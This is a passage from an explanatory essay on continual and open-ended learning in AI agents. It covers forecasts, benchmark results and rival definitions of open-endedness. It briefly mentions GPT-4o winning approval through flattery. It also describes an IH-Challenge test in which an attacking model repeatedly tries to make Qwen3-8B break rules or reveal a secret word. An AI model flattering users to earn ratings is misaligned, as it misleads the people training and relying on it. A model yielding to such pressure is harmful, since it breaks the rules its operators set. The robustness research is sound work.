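If a system can learn enough from notes and long contexts, the difficulties of live updates matter much less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a February 2026 interview with Patel that these may be enough. Amodei described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-term. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei argued that a coding agent that reads a company's whole codebase gets in one session what a new engineer might need six months to learn. Amodei also said that engineers using Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year.

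Amodei also called longer contexts an engineering problem. Companies have to train models on longer texts and find enough memory to run them. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Transformer, similarly argued that simply scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Patel replied in the interview that programming is a special case, because the codebase already contains much of what an engineer needs to know. A video editor's knowledge of an audience and of an employer's taste is mostly unwritten. A job that produced 30,000 tokens of text each working day would produce about 4 million in six months, which could fit in a model's context if contexts keep growing. But Patel later estimated in an essay that an hour of video takes around a million tokens, so an agent that learned by watching footage could fill Amodei's example context in a morning.

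In his June 2026 essay in Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel accepts that models learn quickly in context, that this ability is improving, and that current training is too wasteful to learn much from a single session. He still thinks the lessons have to end up in the parameters, for three reasons. First, a store of context that grows with every user and every month becomes too expensive. Second, people get better at a job by turning experience into intuition rather than keeping a complete record of it. Third, most lessons disappear at the end of a session, even though only real work reveals how an organisation operates and what mistakes the model tends to make there.

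In Patel's best-known argument, a student tries a saxophone for the first time, fails, and writes advice for the next student, who has never played either. Patel thinks that no matter how many students do this, no set of notes would let one of them play well on the first attempt.

The analogy is strongest for skills that people can't put into words. It is weaker for office work, where many lessons are facts or rules that fit in a sentence, like the need to start Redis. A language model is also more like an experienced musician with a new score than like a beginner, because it already has most of the relevant skills.

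The Microsoft experiments give each side some support. The same lessons helped more when trained into the model's parameters than when placed in its context, as Patel would expect. But without any training, the lessons in context had already produced about 77 percent of the improvement on Sokoban (10.7 of 13.9 points) and about 70 percent on Frozen Lake (16.5 of 23.8). The split could be quite different for a large model doing real work, since it would use its context better and have harder things to learn.

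The disagreement is mainly about how much of a job's knowledge people or agents can write down, and how well a model can use millions of tokens of it at once. Amodei acknowledged that a model may perform worse on texts longer than those it trained on. The essay treats this as a warning sign, because if training on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, it may not carry over to running a business either.

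### What happened to the forecasts for 2026

Anthropic's staff had been among the optimists about continual learning. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that it was easier than it looked. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher at the company, went further, predicting it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In the February interview with Patel, Amodei said there was a "good chance" of solving it within a year or two.

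With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast has not come true for released products, if solving the problem means that a model keeps updating its parameters as it learns each user's job. In August, Patel still wrote about continual learning as something to come. On December 2, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the models companies use still don't learn continuously from an organisation's knowledge, and that staff have to guide them repeatedly, like new employees. The article introduces a company that sells a remedy, so it may overstate the problem. But even that remedy uses a separate model to learn how the organisation works and improve prompts before they reach the main model, which stays unchanged.

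Another startup, Engram, is trying to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram co-founder Jessy Lin argues that models now lack an understanding of new situations more than they lack intelligence. The closest approach in wide use is probably Cursor's retraining of Composer, which the company described in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. The retraining updates the model's parameters quickly, but all users get the same update. Cursor is still exploring how to adapt the model to particular organisations.

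Douglas didn't define "satisfying", and someone who counts written memory as learning could call the forecast partly right. *When Memories Get Good* predicted that notes and longer contexts would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without updating the weights. Amodei's forecast runs until early 2028. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes a hypothetical agent at the end of 2027 that works beside someone for a week and gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up would start training on everything the agent had learned, so the developer would need to make sure the agent had earned the rating with good work and not with flattery, as GPT-4o had.

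## How much agents improve with experience

An agent that does well in its tenth week on a job may have learned a lot in the first nine, or it may have been just as good on the first day. To find out, a researcher has to run the same system on the same tasks with and without its accumulated experience. Removing the experience means emptying the memory of an agent that learns through notes, or restoring the starting parameters of one that learns through training. The model's other settings, the tools and the number of attempts have to match in both runs, or differences in them could also affect the results.

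### Forward transfer and forgetting

Experience with earlier tasks can improve an agent's performance on a new one, an effect called forward transfer. The agent can also get worse at tasks it used to do well after it moves on to others, which is called forgetting.

Suppose an agent learns three kinds of office work in order: invoices, travel bookings and contracts. After each one, a tester freezes a copy of the agent and tests it on all three. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of tasks each copy completes.

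| Experience so far | Invoices | Travel | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Invoices | 70 | 40 | 24 |
| Invoices and travel | 64 | 72 | 36 |
| All three | 58 | 66 | 68 |

Forward transfer uses only the scores on work the agent had not yet practised. Experience with invoices raised the travel score by 10 points and the contracts score by 4. Experience with both invoices and travel raised the contracts score by 16. The average of these three gains is 10 points. To measure forgetting, the tester compares the best score after practice with the final one. The invoices score fell from 70 to 58 and the travel score from 72 to 66, so the average loss is 9 points.

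In general, let M(j, k) be the success rate on the k-th kind of work after experience with the first j kinds, out of K kinds in all. Then

forward transfer = average of M(j, k) − M(0, k), over all pairs with 1 ≤ j < k ≤ K

forgetting = average of [highest M(j, k) with j ≥ k] − M(K, k), over k from 1 to K − 1

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for forgetting, but its measure of forward transfer is the success rate on unseen work, without subtracting the agent's score with no experience. By that formula the invented agent's forward transfer would be 33, most of which it had before it learned anything.

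The contracts column also shows why the choice of test tasks matters. That score rose by 48 points, of which 32 came from practice on contracts and only 16 from other kinds of work. An agent that merely memorised answers could improve a great deal on tasks it repeats and have no forward transfer.

### Success on a series of linked assignments

*Continual Learning Exam*, the October 2026 paper that also proposed the five tiers of self-direction, tests agents on 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. More than 50 professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has five levels. Each level is a separate assignment in the same job, and an agent must pass it to unlock the next. In one task, a team makes chips from an old version of a processor design. The agent works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, tests a suspect counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks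 its security, and writes a notice for customers who have already bought chips. The later assignments draw on results from earlier ones.

The professionals also wrote the marking criteria, an average of about 27 per level, and a submission has to meet every one. A separate AI agent does the marking. The researchers tested 17 combinations of harness and model. The models' parameters were fixed, and each combination worked through the tasks in the same order while the harness kept whatever notes and skills it had stored.

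Each combination took the whole exam twice. In one run, it could submit its work once per level. In the other, an agent that failed learned which category of criteria it had missed, but not the right answer, and could revise and resubmit its work. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback and a revision | Tasks finished, with feedback and a revision |
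|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

Opus 5 scored highest of the 17. Feedback and a revision raised scores by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than those in the table.

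These figures measure how well the systems did the work, not how much they learned. Opus 5's 47.7 percent combines the skill it had from training with anything useful in its stored notes. An agent with no notes could also benefit from its earlier work, because the files and application records from one level carry over to the next. Under the paper's distinction between agent and environment, those files and records belong to the environment.

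The 5.3 points don't measure accumulated experience either. An agent that fixes a report after a hint may do no better on the next one. Some second submissions would have passed without feedback, since a model's output varies between attempts. Each extra pass also unlocks another level, which gives the agent more chances to score. Some agents may have saved lessons from the feedback and used them later, but the design can't separate that effect from the others.

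The researchers acknowledge the problem and describe an experiment that would solve it, in which a second group of runs would reset the harness to its initial state before each task, with the same model, feedback and budget. They report no such runs. This experiment would not measure learning within a task, but a researcher could test that with the exam's software, which lets an agent start at any level with the necessary files already prepared. The test could compare an agent that starts at level 4 with one that has worked through levels 1 to 3.

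Higher pass rates at later levels do not by themselves show that agents learn, because agents may reach those levels mainly on easier tasks. In the runs with feedback, the median chance of passing the next level was 55 percent for agents that had passed level 1 and 80 percent for those that had passed level 4, but the second figure covers only tasks on which the agent had already passed four levels. Suppose an agent learns nothing and passes 90 percent of levels in easy tasks and 30 percent in hard ones, with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. It passes 60 percent of the first levels. Easy tasks make up more of what remains, so it passes 75 percent of the second levels it reaches and 84 percent of the third.

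Strict marking may also hold the scores down. The AI marker agreed with human graders on 96.9 percent of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would disagree with the humans on at least one criterion in more than half of submissions with 27 criteria, and one wrong "fail" is enough to end a task. Errors probably cluster in a few difficult submissions, which would reduce the problem, but the researchers report agreement only for individual criteria, not for whole submissions.

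The exam gives clearer evidence about harnesses. Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw each ran the same six models. With feedback and a revision, the models passed an average of 28.2 percent of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 percent in OpenClaw. The models' parameters were identical, so the harness accounts for the difference. Hermes-Agent might be better at storing experience, or only better at managing tools and long contexts.

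### Learning from verdicts and corrections

Tablan and colleagues included the comparison that the exam lacks. They tested customer-service agents on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. When the conversation ends, the benchmark's software checks whether the bank's records are correct.

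Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times, trying every task once before repeating any, and its parameters never changed. The control agent could search the bank's documents but kept nothing between conversations. The other agents had the same documents and a memory that started empty. After each conversation they saved a rule in the form "WHEN the customer is in this situation, THEN take this action".

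The researchers tried two kinds of feedback. With a verdict, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. With a correction, it also received the full list of right actions after a failure. The benchmark supplied both, so the feedback was never wrong, whereas real customers give feedback late, leave it out or make mistakes. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over all four rounds.

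| Model | No memory | Memory with verdicts | Memory with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | Not tested | 39.7 |

The averages understate the final improvement because they include the first round. With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 solved tasks in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 26 to 48. The control agents' results stayed about level, so the memory probably caused the rise.

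The first round is the best test of forward transfer, because by the last tasks an agent's memory held lessons from most of the others. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in that round and Sonnet 5 solved 26, compared with 6 and 22 for their controls. Tablan and colleagues treat these differences as roughly zero and suggest that each banking task depends on its own rule, so a lesson from one is little use in another. The agents improved mainly on tasks they had already seen.

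This raises the suspicion that the memory just stored the answers. When the agent failed and received a correction, the software made it copy the decisive details of the right answer into its rule word for word. The researchers reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent still has to recognise the situation, and that a different model could use the rules too. The first point is partly convincing. The second is weaker evidence, because the other model faced the same 97 tasks and copied answers would help it too.

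The smaller gain from verdicts, 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 7.2), is better evidence that an agent can learn for itself, because the agent received only a verdict and not the answer. It could save an approach that had worked or a warning about one that had failed, but it had to find the right approach by trying again.

A memory could also make an agent worse at tasks it already did well. With corrections, Mistral Large failed all four attempts at 3 of the 13 tasks that its control had solved at least once, though the researchers put this within the range of chance. They also measured how often an agent that had solved a task solved it again in the next round. Mistral Large did so 88 percent of the time with verdicts and 65 percent with corrections. Its control did so 61 percent of the time despite having no memory, because it mostly solved tasks it found easy.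 Corrections helped Mistral Large solve many more tasks but hardly made it more consistent. Sonnet 5 did better, repeating its successes 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for its control.

In another experiment, each model could read, but not add to, the memory that the other had built from corrections. With Sonnet 5's rules, Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4 to 28.9 percent, which was higher than the 24 percent it had reached in its own fourth round. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8 to 31.4 percent with Mistral Large's rules. A company that switches models may therefore be able to keep much of what its old agent learned, at least for recurring problems.

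Each condition ran only once, and the researchers were testing the memory system their own company makes. They released the test software and the data, including the outcome of every attempt, so others can check the results.

### Parameter updates compared with examples in context

Fallah and colleagues tested whether changing a model's parameters works better than putting its experience in the context. Their system, continual learning as a service, records the model's responses and their scores as people use the model. It trains a small set of added parameters in the background, then loads the new version without interrupting the service.

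The test used 100 scenarios from a benchmark called IH-Challenge, which supplies rules and a small program that checks whether a model followed them. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, received several rules, such as never to reveal a secret word. Another model played a user and had up to three attempts to make Qwen3-8B break a rule, adapting after it saw the result of each attempt. Without any learning, Qwen3-8B resisted in 27.2 percent of scenarios.

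The researchers split the scenarios into five groups of 20. After the model learned from each group, they tested it on all five. They compared in-context learning with three training methods. Two of these, PPO and REINFORCE++, are reinforcement learning methods that learn from the score alone. The third, self-distillation, works much like Microsoft's Online Experiential Learning, but the copy of the model that guides the training changes slowly and is given a comment on the attempt instead of a list of lessons. The results are percentages averaged over nine runs.

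| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

Subtracting the starting score of 27.2 gives a forward transfer of about 34 points for self-distillation, 10 for the other training methods and 1 for in-context learning. The 34 points are stronger evidence of learning than self-distillation's final score, which includes scenarios the model had trained on. The banking agents had almost no forward transfer, but their tasks depended on separate rules, whereas every scenario here called for the same general skill of sticking to instructions under pressure.

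Some of the forgetting is probably noise. The in-context version lost 8.9 points although it had learned almost nothing. The formula subtracts the final score from the highest of several scores. Because the scores are noisy, the highest tends to be too high, so even a model that never changed would appear to forget a little.

The system also depends on replay, meaning it trains on stored experience more than once because new examples are scarce. Fallah and colleagues varied how many updates a record could stay in storage before the system deleted it.

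| Updates a record could stay in storage | REINFORCE++ final success | Self-distillation final success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 35.8 | 52.1 |
| 25 | 43.9 | 68.4 |
| 50 | Training collapsed | 75.2 |

Old records cause trouble because an earlier version of the model produced them. Part of the remedy is to compare the two versions with the ratio

ρ = (probability that the current model gives to a token) / (probability that the earlier version gave to it)

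With the limit that PPO and REINFORCE++ used here, a well-scored token stops changing the parameters once ρ exceeds 1.2, when the current model is already 20 percent more likely to produce it. This keeps training from repeatedly reinforcing an old success, but it didn't prevent the collapse at 50 updates. Cursor collects fresh data from every new version, but a small firm has too few users to do that, so it would need replay much more.

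The test used a weak version of in-context learning. The researchers filled the context with raw records of earlier attacks, up to 20,000 tokens, and dropped the oldest when space ran out. In the Microsoft experiments, raw records helped much less than lessons the model had written from them, so a fairer comparison would have used such lessons. The test was also narrow, covering only one small model and one kind of task. It measured forgetting only on earlier attack scenarios, so the trained model could have become worse at mathematics, or too suspicious of ordinary users, without lowering its score.

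### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The strongest models are much better at learning within a session. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation designed and released in March 2026, puts an agent into simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to work them out from what happens when it acts, with no feedback from a person. People who were given no instructions solved all 135 games.

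The score depends on how many actions the agent needs, so random trial and error earns little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25 percent and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. At launch, the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and every leading model scored below 1 percent overall.

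By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness was discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model's score rose to 38.3 percent when the company kept that reasoning and used compaction for long sessions. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such general settings as fair if they are available to all customers and were not developed for the test.

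ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model with both harnesses. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores in percent for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
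|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

This is close to a test with and without experience, since the model and the games are the same and the main difference is how much of its earlier work the system keeps. At the maximum setting, keeping more of that work added 36 points. But the standard harness also keeps notes, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would do with no memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. That comparison combines the effects of a better model and a better harness.

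GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people needed. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote its own tools as it played. For one maze game, it first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, and then one to predict how patrolling guards would move.

Later models have matched this result. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 achieved its score using the provider's harness. The best entry in a separate open competition, whose winning programs can run offline, scored 72.6 percent.

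The rise from under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months came from new models and better harnesses. No agent got there by remembering what it had learned from one game to the next. Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles, since some of the games are public. The standard harness keeps notes for only one game, so the scores don't measure forward transfer between games or forgetting. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and that it is exploring how a future benchmark could test open-ended innovation.

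## What open-ended learning means

Open-ended learning needs an endless supply of new things to learn, which a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 can't provide once an agent has solved every game in it. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) trace the idea in AI to a 1969 text, which argued that a machine could match the unlimited range of the human intellect only if it could learn. They also note that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term in 2022, but very few researchers had tried to define it.

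### A definition based on prediction

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. The system produces a sequence of outputs, such as designs, research papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer who has seen the first t outputs predicts a later one, output T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if it has both of these properties:

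Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E is the average over any randomness in the outputs. Novelty means that, whenever an observer stops watching, there are always outputs further ahead that are harder to predict. Learnability means that watching for longer makes any given future output easier to predict. A small invented table shows both.

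| Outputs seen | Loss on output 2 | Loss on output 3 | Loss on output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | | | 4 |

The losses rise along each row, which shows novelty, and fall down each column, which shows learnability. Four outputs can't prove that a system is open-ended, because the definition covers every future output. But all six losses fit the formula ℓ(t, T) = 2T − t − 1, and a system whose losses always followed it would be open-ended.

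In this example, an observer who has seen everything so far finds each new output harder than the last, with losses of 2, 3 and 4. The definition doesn't require this. If the loss were T − t, the next output would always have a loss of 1, but losses would still rise along each row and fall down each column.

Repeated throws of a fair die fail the test. Once the observer knows that all six faces are equally likely, the logarithmic loss is about 1.79 on every throw, however far ahead. A counter that shows 1, 2, 3 and so on also fails, because the loss is zero on every number once the observer has worked out the rule. In both cases the observer soon has nothing more to learn. Hughes and colleagues also describe a television that keeps switching to a new, unrelated pattern of noise. It can keep surprising the viewer, but it isn't learnable, because earlier patterns don't help the viewer predict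 the next one.

The choice of loss determines what counts as interesting. For example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers may try to predict the methods and ignore the font. The observer has to choose the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise, the student could ignore the papers, invent a different line of research and call the laboratory open-ended because of that research.

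Taken literally, learnability is very demanding, because every additional output has to improve every later prediction. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which the loss may occasionally rise as long as the probability of a rise stays below a small limit.

### How the answer depends on the observer and the time span

The Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for expert players, treating the successive versions of the program during training as its outputs. Later versions made winning moves that professionals would rarely have considered. People who studied the program's play did better against it, but further training produced versions that could beat them again.

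An average player would not judge the program open-ended, because its style eventually becomes too unusual for the player to learn from. An oracle that knew perfect play and judged each version by its results against that play would never find anything new. Only the training can count as open-ended, because a finished program with fixed parameters produces no further versions.

Even for experts, an open-ended system need not explore everything. Researchers later found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat programs built like AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero.

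Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time span. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition up to some time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because both the tasks and the agent's neural network were too limited. An observer would have called it open-ended after two weeks, but probably not after a year.

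The observer's memory can also be the limit. Someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will learn from them for a long time, but will eventually forget the earlier ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule.

### A chat model, its memory and its users

Hughes and colleagues argue that a chat model with fixed parameters is not open-ended for any observer who can model its training data. They reason that the model, like a die, produces its outputs from a fixed distribution, so an observer who has learned that distribution will find nothing novel in them. No human could learn that much, so a chat model may seem open-ended to its users for years.

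They acknowledge that context weakens this argument, because new material in the context changes what the model writes. But something has to supply that material. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) examined 15 long simulations of language models interacting with one another. The models kept producing new wording, but the meaning quickly narrowed to a small range near where it began. A simple decay curve fitted to the first 50 rounds partly predicted where each model would level off.

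An agent with memory can bring in material from its surroundings and keep it, which makes open-endedness possible but doesn't ensure it. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) tested an agent that set its own goals and stored what it learned. The agent kept generating the same tasks and failed to recognise what was worth storing. The paper attributes this to training that rewards solving one well-defined problem at a time, and suggests that different training could fix it.

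Memory can also lie outside the agent. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents with limited lifespans live in a simulated world where they must gather energy to survive. They can write texts that remain after they die, and later agents can build on those texts. The experiments produced branching families of texts, shared norms and attempts at government. The models' parameters were fixed, so any accumulated knowledge was in the agents' surroundings. The results show that agents can build on earlier work, but they don't show that agents would do so indefinitely.

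The case for open-endedness is strongest when the system is defined to include the model, its users and the company that retrains it. Users bring new problems, and Hughes and colleagues point out that the training data is no longer really fixed when the company retrains the model on some of their conversations. However, human science and culture were producing new and learnable things long before chat models existed. To find out what the model adds, a researcher would have to compare the same community with and without it.

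### Rival definitions

Sigaud and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which a process is open-ended for an observer if, however long it has run, it will still produce something the observer considers new. The observer doesn't have to learn anything from it.

This definition is applied mainly to agents that pursue goals. An agent is autotelic if it generates its own goals and teachable if other people or agents can influence those goals. Neither property makes an agent open-ended, because it could keep choosing from the same ten goals. Under this definition, open-endedness also differs from continual learning. An agent that switches forever between the same few strategies as conditions change may never stop learning, but it isn't open-ended because it produces nothing new.

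The two definitions differ on an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. It never runs out of new goals, so a naive observer in Sigaud and colleagues' sense would call it open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues recognise that this case is trivial. One remedy is a stricter observer who accepts only goals that are interestingly new. Another is to require new kinds of goals, such as drawing after counting. Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes the counting agent without requiring a judgement about what is interesting, but it needs an observer whose predictions someone can measure.

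Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that neither definition requires the system to get better at anything. A chess program that kept inventing elaborate ways to lose could satisfy both. They propose measuring how much useful information an agent needs in order to reach a given level of reward, which they call the bit-equivalent:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(W; A) for which the average reward is at least ρ

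Here W is everything unknown about the environment, A is the agent's action, and I(W; A) is how much information the action carries about the environment. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep improving so that the bit-equivalent of its reward grows in proportion to time.

Zhu and Van Roy's example of open-ended learning amounts to an endless row of switches, each of which raises or lowers the reward by an unknown amount. On average a switch subtracts 1, and only about 16 percent of them help. The agent has to learn which ones help and may turn on as many as it likes, so it can always do better by finding another good one. Choosing among ten slot machines with unknown payouts is not open-ended, because it takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to specify the best machine, and no further information helps after that.

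This definition best fits the everyday idea of learning because it excludes novelty that serves no purpose. But it requires a reward, and Zhu and Van Roy have worked out the definition only for simple choice problems of this kind.

### A measure from artificial life

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated evolving worlds, had to measure open-endedness long before language models existed. In the 1990s Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed statistics for this, which Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* summarises. Diversity is the number of species. Activity is the size of each species' population over its lifetime, minus what would be expected by chance, which researchers estimate by running a copy of the simulation with natural selection switched off. New activity is the share of species that have just become successful enough to cross a threshold.

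| Class | Diversity | Average accumulated activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2 | Bounded | Unbounded | None |
| 3 | Bounded | Bounded | Positive |
| 4 | Unbounded | Positive | Positive |

Only class 4 is both creative and unlimited. The fossil record since the Cambrian belongs to it, but none of the artificial worlds Bedau had tested by about 2000 do. Standish cautions that growing diversity in the fossil record doesn't have to come from evolution becoming more inventive, because the breakup of one supercontinent into six continents could alone have multiplied the number of species by about 3.5.

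*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) criticises the statistics for ignoring whether new activity builds on earlier achievements. *Genesis* (2026) shows why this matters in 12 simulations of 10,000 generations each, which gradually removed the fitness function, the outside score that favours some organisms over others. Seven stayed active without it, but the complexity of what evolved levelled off in all seven.

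A newer kind of measure uses an AI model as the observer. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each image from a simulation by subtracting its highest similarity to any earlier image from 1. These scores are easy to calculate, but they measure only novelty, not learnability.

### Systems designed to be open-ended

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generates obstacle courses while it trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. Each course has its own walker. The program makes new courses by randomly altering old ones, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also regularly tests whether a walker from one course does better on another than that course's own walker, and if so, copies it there.

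POET's walkers crossed obstacle courses that the same training method couldn't solve, either from scratch or by practising on gradually harder versions of the same course. The walkers needed skills from unrelated courses, and nobody could have known in advance which ones.

The original POET could vary only a few features, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. *Enhanced POET* (2020) let small neural networks draw the ground instead, which allowed far more varied terrain. It also introduced a measure of progress, which counted the courses that were suitably difficult for every walker so far and were later solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET ran for 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Its count was still rising at the end, though a little more slowly after the first 30,000 rounds. The paper attributes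 the slowdown to harder courses needing more training, but predicts that the program would eventually run out of new courses that a walker could physically cross.

Language models made it possible to try the same idea in richer worlds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 play Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and make tools. GPT-4's parameters never changed. The system repeated these steps:

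1. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to what the agent had and what it had already done.
2. It wrote a program to carry out the task, and revised it using the game's responses and error messages.
3. A second copy of GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete.
4. If so, the system saved the program in a library of skills for later use. If four attempts failed, it moved on to another task.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. It made diamond tools in one of three runs, and none of the earlier agents did. Its skill library also helped in a new world, where Voyager completed four unfamiliar tasks in about 18 to 21 rounds each with the library and 26 to 36 without it.

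These results are good evidence that an agent can accumulate skills with a fixed model, but weaker evidence of open-ended discovery. The researchers had prompted GPT-4 to find as many diverse things as possible. *Lomekwi* (2026) points out that GPT-4's training had also covered the basics of Minecraft, for example that zombies drop rotten flesh, so some of what looked like discovery was recall. 160 rounds are also too few to show whether the discoveries would have continued. The number of items must level off eventually, because the game contains a finite number.

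*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applies POET's approach to language models. The system merges existing models to make new ones, while a larger model writes increasingly varied test questions. The system keeps the models that do well on different questions. The measure of success is coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly.

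Groups of eight evolved models had 10.19 percent better coverage, on average, than a single much larger model, but the larger model had only one attempt at each question. Compared with one ordinary model that had eight attempts, the groups' average advantage was 2.04 percent, and they did worse in one of the four model families. Coverage improved as the runs went on, but the larger model that wrote the questions stayed fixed, and the system discarded any question that no model could solve.

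A better test of whether AI models can sustain novelty would compare them with people. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using Picbreeder, a website where people created pictures together from 2008 until about 2016. A user picked a favourite from a set of images, the site produced random variations of it, and the user picked again. Users could publish their results for others to build on. This led to unexpected discoveries, such as a picture of a car that descended from pictures of a face, an eye and a frog.

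Earle and colleagues replaced the people with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images. They ran 2,000 sessions for each setting and repeated this six times. The table gives two measures of how varied the published pictures are, one based on their appearance and the other on descriptions that a model wrote. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Who chose the pictures | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
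|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini, standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With standard settings, the model produced hardly more variety than random choice. It published dozens of near-copies of the same forms and kept returning to them. A longer memory of its choices didn't reliably increase variety, and in one setting it led to a huge number of almost identical soda cans.

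Giving the model 1,000 personalities seemed to solve the problem, raising the measured variety of meaning slightly above the human level. But 10 to 20 percent of those pictures were noisy patterns that no one could interpret, and the researchers suspect that the model writing the descriptions misinterpreted them. If we measure novelty without learnability, we can mistake such noise for variety.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so greater general ability didn't automatically bring more variety. The researchers didn't test the stronger models released since, and Picbreeder is only one activity, and a rather unusual one.

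### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues use their definition to argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended. Their argument has roughly these steps:

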